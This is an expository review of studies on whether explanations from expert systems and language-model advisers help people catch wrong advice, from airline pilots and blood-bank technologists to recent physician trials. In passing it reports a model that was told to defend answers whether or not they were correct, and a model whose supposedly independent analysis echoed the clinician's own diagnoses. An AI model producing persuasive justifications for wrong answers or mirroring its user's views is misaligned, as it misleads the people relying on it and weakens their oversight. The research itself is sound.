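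An operator who never gives way to the system gets 80 cases right and would get 90 right by obeying it, so persuasion would improve that operator's results. But operators who can tell good advice from bad do worse if they stop objecting. A researcher who records only acceptance cannot distinguish the two outcomes.

In a 1980s experiment, researchers tested a program that gave advice on treating depression. They had designed it for doctors who were not psychiatrists, but also asked psychiatrists to evaluate it. Explanations improved the non-psychiatrists' attitudes towards the recommendations. Among psychiatrists, the effect depended on the content of the particular recommendation and explanation.

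The psychiatrists' mixed response is the more encouraging result. It would make sense if they were comparing each explanation with their own knowledge and finding some better than others. The researchers thought it consistent with the view that explanations help physicians decide whether advice is reasonable. However, the result concerns only attitudes, and the approval of the non-psychiatrists, who needed the program most, depended least on the content.

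### Toulmin's model and the auditors

Ye and Johnson based their experiment with auditors on a model of argument. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin had proposed the best-known model of this kind in 1958, to describe how people argue in practice, in a law court for example, where formal logic fits badly. It divides an argument into six parts, which the advice about the feed valve can illustrate:

| Part | What it does | In the valve example |
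|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | Shut the feed valve |
| Data | Gives the facts of the case | The vessel is losing its cooling and the valve is open |
| Warrant | Links facts of this kind to the claim | Rule 2 |
| Backing | Supports the warrant | The reaction gives off heat as long as the chemical enters |
| Qualifier | Gives the strength of the conclusion | Almost certainly |
| Rebuttal | Names the exceptions | Unless the feed line is carrying chilled solvent |

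A rule trace contains the data, the warrant and the claim, and a justification adds the backing. Repeating the warrant will not convince someone who doubts it, so under the model, justifications should persuade people more than traces do. A strategic explanation has no obvious place in the table because it concerns which claim to examine first.

In a laboratory study, Ye and Johnson had 20 practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated diagnostic system that offered all three kinds of explanation. The auditors found its advice more acceptable when it was explained. Justifications did better than the other two kinds, which fits the model.

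Ye and Johnson expected the finding to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgment, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Persuasion is also riskiest in those fields. An auditor persuaded of a wrong conclusion about a company's accounts, for example, may not discover the mistake for a long time.

Of the six parts, the rebuttal would probably help an operator most in catching errors, because it states when the advice fails. An operator who reads "unless the feed line is carrying chilled solvent" knows what to check. An operator given only the backing has to work out the exception from the causes, perhaps during an alarm.

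### Insolvency specialists and a review of the evidence

A larger experiment, published in 2006, involved 146 insolvency professionals, 64 of them partners or managers and 82 in less senior posts. They used a fully working system for a complex judgment task, whereas many earlier researchers had used simulated systems. The system offered two sets of explanations. "Feedforward" explanations appeared while the user was entering information and described in general terms how pieces of information were related. "Feedback" explanations came after the recommendation and gave the system's reasons for it.

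Users followed the recommendation more closely when explanations were available. Less experienced users used feedforward explanations and definitions more, while experts preferred feedback explanations and accounts of procedure. The more feedback explanations experts used, the more closely they followed the advice.

This result is surprising because experts could have been expected to use the explanations to find fault. They may have examined the reasons and found them good. But the experts chose how many explanations to read, and those already inclined to agree may have read more. Following the advice more closely would improve their decisions only if the system was right where they had doubted it.

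In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat reviewed the research up to 1999. They found that explanations mattered to people mainly when the advice seemed anomalous, when they wanted to learn, or when they lacked specific knowledge they needed to help solve the problem. People would not use an explanation that took too much effort to get. Gregor and Benbasat therefore recommended making explanations specific to the case and displaying them automatically where this would not be obtrusive, or otherwise putting them behind a link.

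They also concluded that well-designed explanations had improved users' performance and learning, as well as their opinions of the system. This supports explanation more strongly than the acceptance studies do, but users can perform better by following a good system more often, without being able to recognise its mistakes.

Their first circumstance, a perceived anomaly, covers many of the disagreements in the opening calculation. It does not cover operators who make the same mistake as the system, or those who have no opinion yet and find nothing odd about a wrong answer. Displaying explanations automatically would show both kinds of operator the reasons, but neither would have a particular motive to examine them.

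### When an explanation persuades by itself

Gönül and colleagues varied the wording of explanations but kept the advice the same. They gave 116 business students at Bilkent University in Ankara 30 graphs of figures changing over time. Each came with a forecast of the next value, a range meant to contain that value 95 percent of the time, and a written justification. The students then made their own final forecasts, and the researchers took smaller adjustments to the advice as a sign that students accepted it more.

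All the students saw the same graphs and forecasts, but the explanations they read were either long or short, and worded either confidently or tentatively. Long, confident explanations led students to accept more of the forecast ranges. The students may reasonably have treated confidence as a clue to quality, as people do with human advisers, but a programmer can add confident wording to any forecast, accurate or not.

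Psychologists had already found that explaining something can make it seem more likely, which is known as the explanation effect. In 1977 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and colleagues gave people case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain a later event, such as a patient's suicide. They then judged the event more likely, even if they had known from the start that it was hypothetical. In a 1991 review of such experiments, Derek Koehler argued that a person who temporarily treats a hypothesis as true interprets the evidence in terms of it and searches less for alternatives.

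The people in Ross and Lepper's experiment wrote their own explanations, which probably takes more commitment than reading one on a screen. But an operator who tries to follow a program's argument also has to suppose for a moment that its conclusion is right. This could account for some of the extra agreement in the acceptance studies, and it would also increase agreement with wrong conclusions. To distinguish this effect from better judgment, researchers have to include advice they know is wrong.

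### Technicians who followed and technicians who led

Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and David Woods published an early study of this kind in 1987. They observed technicians using an expert system to find faults in an electromechanical device. The system requested tests and measurements, the technician carried them out and entered the results, and the system eventually named the fault. Its designers had given the technician the job of gathering data.

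The work often departed from the path the designers had planned. Instructions left out details that the technicians had to supply, people entered wrong readings, and some conditions arose that the designers had not foreseen. Technicians who passively followed the on-screen instructions could go far in the wrong direction. Technicians did better when they formed their own idea of the fault and used it to judge whether the instructions still made sense.

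The technicians were not randomly assigned to be active or passive, so the active ones may have known more about the device. Either way, the system depended on knowledge that its design gave people no chance to use. A rule trace would have helped with only some of the problems. A technician who had misread an instruction would find the wrong reading in the trace, but would recognise it as wrong only with some idea of what the reading should have been.

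### Thirty pilots and a line of storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested airline pilots with a computer that sometimes gave poor advice. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Their task was to change an aircraft's route in mid-flight because of bad weather. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the planning program:

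- **Sketching.** The pilot drew a route on a map by clicking on navigation points. The computer calculated fuel, arrival time and the best altitudes.
- **Constraints.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and the computer then found the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic.** The computer displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began, avoiding all forecast turbulence and rain. The pilot could still sketch routes or change the limits.

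All the pilots worked through the same four cases and thought aloud as they did so. The third case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms, some of them taller than the aircraft could fly. Layton and colleagues chose it because the computer's first suggestion was poor. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, and so recommended an eastern route between two severe storms that might grow and join together. A western route was more sensible. The number of pilots who chose the eastern route was:

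| Version | Chose the poor eastern route (of 10) | Explored more than one kind of route in detail (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 | 5 |
| Constraints | 3 | 3 |
| Automatic | 4 | 9 |

The right-hand column shows that nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion worked out an alternative in detail, more than in either of the other groups, so a failure to look at alternatives doesn't explain what went wrong. Several of them drew the western route, noticed moderate turbulence in its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then accepted the eastern route by default, without considering what would happen if its storms moved. One pilot who did this said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

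Layton and colleagues therefore called "overreliance" too shallow a label. It correctly describes the outcome, since these pilots accepted wrong advice, but it does little to help someone redesign the program. Asking the pilots to consider alternatives would have achieved nothing, because they had already done so. They needed to examine the computer's route as closely as they examined their own.

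In the first case, sketching encouraged pilots to think about the forecast's uncertainty. A storm lay across the route from Portland to the Chicago area, and all 30 pilots went north of it. The ten who were sketching had to choose each leg in turn. When they reached the point where they could begin turning south, they had to zoom in on the map, and they saw how closely the shorter leg passed the storm. Some then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved north, and six of the ten chose a route that stayed further away. Of the 20 pilots with the other versions, 18 accepted the computer's closer route, usually after looking only at the national map. Both routes were reasonable, but most of the pilots who didn't sketch had not considered that the forecast might be wrong.

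Drawing routes by hand also had drawbacks. In the second case, four of the ten pilots who sketched routes went south of a storm into headwinds, using about 3 percent more fuel and taking about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in this group had not looked at the winds. Only one of the other 20 pilots avoided the better northern side. In the San Antonio case, one pilot's sketched route around the entire storm system used 24 percent more fuel than the western route. Another pilot drew the dangerous eastern route without any suggestion from the computer, by choosing one leg at a time and never comparing the whole route with an alternative.

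With ten pilots in each group, a difference of one against four could easily be chance. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) reports the evaluation with 27 airline dispatchers as well as the 30 pilots. It concludes that a recommendation early in people's own work changes how they assess the situation and weigh the options, and that a poor recommendation can strongly influence them towards a poor decision. The thinking aloud supports this because it shows where in the work the influence occurred.

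In the fourth case, a storm near Dallas, a pilot could disagree with the computer without either being wrong. The computer suggested passing to the north, which saved three minutes and about 2 percent of the fuel. Pilots normally prefer to pass upwind of a storm, which here meant to the south because the storm was drifting northeast. A third of the pilots chose the southern route, judging it worth the extra fuel. The opening calculation assumes that each question has a right answer, but the disagreement here was partly about how much weight to give safety.

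The program displayed the route, the weather, the time and the fuel, but gave no reasons for its routes. The information was accurate but incomplete. A line stating that the eastern route was safe only if the storms moved as forecast would have given the pilots the rebuttal in Toulmin's sense. It might have helped, since every pilot knew that forecasts can be wrong, but Layton and colleagues did not test it. They proposed that the computer display the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to compare them, and warn when a route passed too close to a developing problem. They cautioned that pilots might then consider only the displayed routes.

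### Responsible, but with only two options

A user who can only accept or reject the machine's answer is in what Woods called a responsibility/authority double-bind. The user is responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to overrule the machine. In practice, a user who overrules it and turns out to be wrong will have to explain why, so the easiest course may be to accept every answer. A user who resents this may instead find reasons to call the machine unreliable and reject every answer. These two responses are the first two rows in the table of imaginary operators, and neither uses what the operator knows about the particular case.

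A physician who refers a patient to a specialist avoids this problem because the specialist usually takes over both the decision and the responsibility for it. An expert system takes over the reasoning but leaves its user responsible for the decision. Woods quotes a similar complaint about programs for designing integrated circuits, that the engineer must either let the program do the whole job or do it all himself. If the program leaves five wires unconnected, he has to fix them without knowing why it placed anything where it did, so he must rethink the entire design.

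Confidence figures could make the choice harder. Woods pointed out that the methods used to calculate them often supported only a ranking, but the display encouraged users to treat the size of the gaps between the numbers as meaningful. The figures also didn't settle whether to act on the most likely diagnosis or on a less likely one with worse consequences. MYCIN's extra weight for *Pseudomonas* had already raised this problem.

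Some developers also had commercial reasons to withhold explanations. Woods had heard them worry that competitors could collect enough rule traces to build a similar system. Others feared that technicians who learned diagnosis from good explanations might leave and start competing businesses. But operators who learn nothing from the system are less able to see when it is wrong.

### How a supervisor loses the skill to object

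Operators can object to advice only if they know enough to see that something is wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation tends to destroy this knowledge. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer controlled the process and a person watched, ready to take over.

Manual skill declines without use. An experienced operator can change a process smoothly with a few actions, but after a long period of watching it run, he may overshoot and have to correct, as a beginner does. When he takes over, he cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. He also usually takes over because something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal operation.

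Knowledge of the process fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn it by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom teaching cannot fully replace practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

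A supervisor also needs current information. Operators who controlled a plant manually would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching a screen needs time to develop that feel. Experiments on vigilance had also shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens.

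If lack of practice lowers the accuracy of the operator in the opening example from 80 percent to 65, while the system stays at 90, the two will disagree in 38 cases out of 100, and the system will be right in 83 percent of those. The operator then has to choose between their own answer and the system's more often, must choose correctly a larger share of the time to do better than always following the system, and has less knowledge to choose with.

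Bainbridge called the operator's job of checking a computer's decisions "an impossible task". Designers install the computer because it decides better than the operator, so it is unclear whose decision should prevail when the two differ. The computer may also consider more factors, faster, than anyone could follow, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable overall.

Bainbridge concluded that if an operator must monitor the details, the computer has to use methods and criteria the operator can understand, at a speed the operator can follow, even if other methods are technically more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to the point where the disagreement begins. Michie and Johnston made much the same demand a year later, but Bainbridge's is narrower and easier to defend because it applies only where someone has to check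 the details. She thought failures that happen within seconds required a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences were unacceptable.

Even a readable decision takes time to check. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's. She also knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless a manager was present. They may have been rejecting good control decisions, but they were also practicing manual control.

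She suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, where this was impossible, practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so training should include general strategies for solving problems. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might require the greatest investment in training.

*Ironies of Automation* argues from other people's research on skill and attention, and Bainbridge did not run an experiment on explanations. Its claim about lost skill is most convincing for operators who only supervise, and less so for a physician who uses a program for one patient in twenty and still practises on the other nineteen.

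### Critiquing: the user goes first

In an approach designers called critiquing, the user proposes a diagnosis or plan and the system comments on it. This approach makes sense if people lose skill by watching and judge better when they do the work themselves.

Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe adapted ONCOCIN, the Stanford chemotherapy program, to work this way in 1983. Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues, in *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, describe its main parts as the Reasoner, which applied the rules, and the Interviewer, which handled the exchange with the physician. In its original form ONCOCIN recommended a treatment, and physicians who wanted something slightly different had to override it. They found this annoying, especially when the difference was a small change in dose. In the critiquing version:

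1. The physician enters a treatment plan.
2. The program works out its own plan from the same facts.
3. It compares the two and ignores differences too small to matter.
4. It explains the differences that remain.

If the program's plan and the physician's contain the same drugs but the physician has halved one dose, the program can explain only that dose. This explanation is shorter than a full trace and covers the point the physician has to decide, and a physician who agrees with the program has almost nothing to read. A physician who disagrees has already considered the patient independently, so the program's opinion comes too late to influence how she first sees the case, whereas the early suggestion did influence how the pilots first saw theirs.

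Research on human advisers gave some support to this arrangement. Woods describes studies by James Alty and Michael Coombs of people seeking help from a university's computing advisers. In unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser took control, asked for particular facts, thought for a while and gave a solution with little explanation of how they had reached it. This usually solved the immediate problem but often missed the underlying one. In the better meetings, both people helped decide what the problem was and which facts mattered. The unsatisfactory meetings closely resemble a consultation with MYCIN.

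Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues tested critiquing in blood banks. Before a transfusion, a medical technologist has to identify any antibodies in the patient's blood that would attack the donor's red cells. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with sample cells with known surface markers, then uses the pattern of reactions to rule out some antibodies and confirm others. An early mistake, such as ruling out an antibody on weak evidence, can make the final answer wrong.

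*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, a 1990s paper by Guerlain, Smith and colleagues that the journal put online in 2020, reports a pilot study in which 32 certified technologists used one of two designs. The computer either completed parts of the analysis on request or criticised the technologists' work as they did the whole analysis themselves. Technologists who could have the computer complete parts of the analysis made 29 percent more errors.

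*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) reports a second comparison, in which technologists worked on four cases with either a critiquing program or no help. Those with the program misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases (p < 0.000005). They tended to do better even on a case for which the program's knowledge was not fully adequate.

Of the cases in these studies, that one came closest to a good outcome under bad advice. Guerlain and colleagues' explanation was that the computer could look for errors in the technologist's reasoning, while the technologist, who was doing the analysis, had a basis for judging the computer's comments. Similarly, the pilots noticed the uncertainty in the forecast when they had to choose each leg themselves. But the result is still a trend on a single case, and a faulty comment on one step may be easier to dismiss than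 a complete wrong answer.

Critiquing has its own weaknesses. When the user and the program make the same mistake, the program does not flag it, and the user may take the lack of criticism as confirmation. The user must still do the whole task and enter the plan, so the method saves little labour. Critiquing also starts from the user's proposal, which may be far from the best solution. A critiquing program could have warned the pilots about headwinds on the southern route, but a pilot who had drawn a route around the entire storm system would have needed a new route more than comments on the old one.

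Time is a further constraint. *Critiquing* reports on TraumAID, a program its developers first built to plan treatment for severely injured patients. They evaluated it before considering how it should communicate its plans to influence physicians and benefit patients. They proposed that physicians tell the program what they intended to do and receive a critique in response. In an emergency, the program has to receive that intention before the physician acts on it, and the critique has to be short enough to read while there is still time to change the plan.

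## Trials with machine-learning advice: do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

A critiquing program could object to a physician's plan because specialists had supplied the knowledge behind the objection. Learned models contain no expert-written rules. A computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's answers fit past cases, and nobody writes down a reason that an operator could read. Designers of learned models have had to offer other kinds of explanation:

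- **Highlighted inputs** mark the words of a text or the parts of an image that most affected the answer. On an image, the result is called a heat map.
- **Feature weights** are numbers showing how far each item, such as age or blood pressure, moved the answer up or down.
- **Similar cases** are examples from the training data that resemble the present one.
- **Generated text** is an argument in ordinary language, usually written by a language model.

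Generated text comes closest to what an expert would say, though it may not give the model's real reasons. Showing a similar case also resembles expert reasoning, since physicians often compare a patient with one they remember. Highlights and weights resemble it least, because they supply data without what Toulmin called a warrant, the reason the data support the conclusion. For example, a heat map can mark a shadow on an X-ray but doesn't explain what the shadow means, as a radiologist would.

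### When the model is no better than the person

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when a learned model's advice came with explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these experiments the model was usually far more accurate than the people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the model's help. The model alone was right 87 percent of the time, so involving people made the answers less accurate.

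Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the model and people were about equally accurate. Online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test. The model was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and paid extra for high scores. After screening, each group had about 100 people. One group saw the model's answer and a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

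On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82 percent. With the model's answer and confidence score they reached 89 percent, better than people or the model alone. Adding an explanation gave 88 percent. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks, because on beer reviews and logic questions they raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong.

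The logic questions are more troubling because a person wrote the arguments. One of the researchers condensed a test-preparation book's explanations for the correct options, then wrote arguments in the same style for the wrong ones. The arguments read like an expert's reasons, and they persuaded people of wrong answers.

Book reviews were an exception, as explaining the model's answer improved participants' accuracy by 5 percent when the model was wrong. People working alone easily avoided most of the mistakes the model made on book reviews, so participants may have learned early to distrust it.

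### Heat maps and a biased model

A heat map might still help by showing that a model is using the wrong evidence. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised trial, published in 2023, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

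Each clinician saw six cases with a model's ratings. In three of them the researchers had deliberately biased the model, for example so that it rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also received heat maps. Without any model, clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
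|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps may have reduced the harm from the biased models by about two points, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The trial can't rule out a benefit of up to seven points, though even that would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without the model.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician could use this clue only if she noticed that the model was responding to bone, connected bone density with age, and concluded that the model was using age as a shortcut. She would then know to ignore the rating, but the map would not have helped her work out what was wrong with the patient's lungs.

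Heat maps also added little to unaltered advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

### Answers that are cheap to check

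These results fit Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person check the answer. Both had worked on the experiments with reviews and logic questions.

Even in Fok and Weld's example of a maze, a drawn route can confirm that there is a way out, but a route that goes through a wall doesn't prove that there is no other. Whether one route is enough also depends on the question. If a maze has three exits and the program names the nearest, one route can't confirm the claim, though Fok and Weld expected that showing the shortest route to each exit would.

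A cited source can work in the same way. If a program answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can check the answer without reading further. Highlighting a passage doesn't work for a film review. A program that calls a review favourable may highlight praise for the special effects in the first line, while the last line calls the film terrible. The reader has to read the whole review to check the answer, so the program saves them no work.

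A heat map is more like the film review. At best it exposes a serious flaw, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld thought this would seldom help, because a model can be wrong for a reason that looks sensible or right for a bad reason. Clinicians did not benefit even when the map showed the biased pneumonia model's flaw, a case that goes beyond the ones Fok and Weld had in mind.

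Fok and Weld also classified 29 earlier results. They judged that the explanations allowed people to check the answer in five cases, and in all five the person and the model together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three a confidence score without an explanation worked too. However, they already knew the experiments' outcomes when they sorted the explanations. They also counted a trivia-quiz study as a success, although Bansal and colleagues had listed it among the studies where people and model together did not beat the model alone.

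*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) tested this more directly, using mazes. It treated checking an answer as an effort that people weigh against the benefits. Participants chose among four exits with help from a simulated program that was right 80 percent of the time. Some saw only its answer, some saw its route drawn on the maze, and some received the route as written directions ("left, up, right"). When the program was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

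The researchers predicted that explanations would help more in large mazes, which take a long time to solve, than in small ones that anyone can solve at a glance. They also expected a drawn route to help more than written directions, which a person has to trace step by step. Explanations did reduce over-reliance in these experiments, which are among Fok and Weld's five successes. But few professional decisions have a sign of error as clear as a route that crosses a wall.

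Recognising a wrong answer is also only half the job. Fok and Weld imagine a program that is right just 10 percent of the time but whose explanations let people detect every error. If the program is right with probability m, and a person working alone is right with probability h, they will together be right with probability

m + (1 − m)h.

Someone who is 80 percent accurate alone reaches 82 percent with this program, and someone who is 50 percent accurate reaches 55 percent. Both detect every mistake the program makes, but the less accurate person often has no better answer to replace it with.

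### A passage from the source or an argument about it

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of checking facts that a language model had extracted from articles about endangered animals. The researchers arranged for about 30 percent of the answers to be wrong. One wrong answer stated that a bird study's main finding was a 35 percent rise in breeding success, when the article reported a fall in nest predation from 53 to 22 percent.

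One group checked the answers against the full article. A second group saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third read a language model's explanation of why the answer was right. People who saw the three paragraphs were about as accurate as those with the full article, and faster. People who read the explanations were also faster, but they caught fewer of the errors. The problem appeared to be worse for complicated answers.

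The researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, whether or not it was correct, which put the explanations at a disadvantage. Sometimes the model explained that the answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations too. The experiment therefore shows the danger of explanations written to defend an answer, and many expert systems used justifications in this way. A model asked to look for mistakes might have done better.

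### Physicians and citations that seem to fit

Checking a source is harder when the question requires medical judgment. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a program that searched dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then gave an answer with the passages it had used. The participants were 46 physicians from 21 countries, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions in a session planned to last 20 to 30 minutes. For each question they:

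1. chose an answer alone;
2. saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, with relevant sentences highlighted;
3. rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer;
4. kept or changed their own answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. What they did when they disagreed with CORA depended heavily on whether they thought any passage supported it:

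| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician stood firm | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians rejected nearly all of CORA's wrong answers when they judged the passages irrelevant, but they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. A passage about the right disease or drug could easily look as if it established a wrong answer, though no passage could have done so.

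These counts can also be compared with the disagreement calculation for older systems. In 219 decisions, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of these (78 percent), and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 141 (64 percent). Across all decisions, CORA was right 87.5 percent of the time, so physicians would have done better by accepting every answer than the 82.6 percent they achieved. Accepting every answer would be harder to beat with a stronger model. When CORA used GPT-5, it scored 93 percent on the larger set of questions from which the researchers drew their sample.

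The most worrying figure, 35 percent, comes from only 23 decisions. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so physicians already inclined to switch may have rated them generously. No group saw answers without citations, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the passages and how much from CORA's answer or a second look at the question.

Other research has found that sources help people resist bad advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on a language model's answers, right or wrong, while sources reduced over-reliance. The two findings are compatible because a source helps when readers can see that it fails to support the answer, as the dermatologists did in 23 of 25 cases, but does harm when they can't tell a passage on the right topic from one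 that answers the question.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans, with no upper time limit. One group had no help. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three formats: with little or no explanation, as a list of the five likeliest diagnoses with short reasons, or with step-by-step reasoning. The errors were GPT-4's own, and their number varied with the format:

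| Format | Average length in words | Leading diagnosis right (of 20) | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 | 15 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 209 | 13 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 | 16 | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was itself right or wrong.)

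Radiologists who read the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

The figures for wrong diagnoses support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30 percent of the time whether or not they saw the reasoning behind it. Part of the gain must have come from better advice, since GPT-4 made fewer mistakes when it wrote out its steps. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was no longer significant when the researchers used only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. As they point out, this excludes cases where the model's help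 made more difference, but those are also the cases where the groups received different advice.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a more discouraging result. Lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased lists greatly reduced the benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. The two studies' results may differ because the radiologists could compare each step with the scan in front of them, while physicians who knew little about a rare disease may have had no way to test the steps. Neither study examined this directly.

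Experience seems to help people resist wrong advice, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy fell when the suggestions were wrong, from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

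Training in the use of AI does not guarantee that people will reject wrong answers either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

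Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. The second score covers all six cases, including three with sound recommendations. If those three helped both groups equally, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice the overall difference. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have prevented a larger loss.

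### Deciding first, and comparing the two answers

One remedy is to have physicians commit to an answer before they see the advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 American clinicians and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. In one group, 43 clinicians worked through each case with ordinary reference sources, then saw the model's analysis and could revise their answers. The other 27 saw the model's analysis first. In both groups, the model then produced a table of where it and the clinician agreed or disagreed, with evidence for and against each diagnosis.

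Clinicians who answered first scored 75 percent before seeing the model's analysis and 82 percent afterwards. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85 percent, which was not significantly different from 82, but they did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. They spent 631 seconds on each case, against 688 for clinicians who answered first, though this difference could have been due to chance.

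These results seem to contradict the experiment with airline pilots, where an early suggestion drew people towards a poor route. The difference is probably due to the quality of the advice. The model alone scored nearly 90 percent in this trial, so a clinician who leaned towards its first suggestion usually benefited. The pilots did worse in a case chosen because the suggestion was bad. An average over all cases can't show whether deciding first protects clinicians when the model is wrong.

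Having the clinician decide first also created a new problem, because the clinician's answer apparently influenced the model's. In a sample of cases where the clinician had answered first, the model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the model went first. The clinician could then mistake the model's agreement for independent confirmation. A designer could prevent this by having the model finish its analysis before it receives the clinician's answer.

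The comparison table may have been the more useful part. An earlier trial by many of the same researchers used the same cases but gave physicians an ordinary language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians in that trial scored 76 percent and took 519 seconds per case with the model, compared with 74 percent and 565 seconds without it. Neither difference was significant. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement in the later trial to the design of the collaboration. That is plausible, but clinicians in the later trial also had to enter every case into the program, while those in the earlier trial only had access to the model. Only a trial comparing the program with and without the table could separate the two effects.

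### Arguments for more than one answer

Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting the evidence for both possible answers to each review. In a pilot study, this led to less over-reliance than highlighting only the evidence for the model's answer, but people also gained less when the model was right. The researchers then designed explanations that showed both sides only when the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, as intended, but they did not necessarily know which answer was right, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

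The radiologists' list of five diagnoses had the opposite effect, since those who saw it were the most likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and discourage people from thinking of others. Another difference is that the review highlights showed evidence for both possible answers, while the list ranked five diagnoses with a short justification for each but no arguments against the top one.

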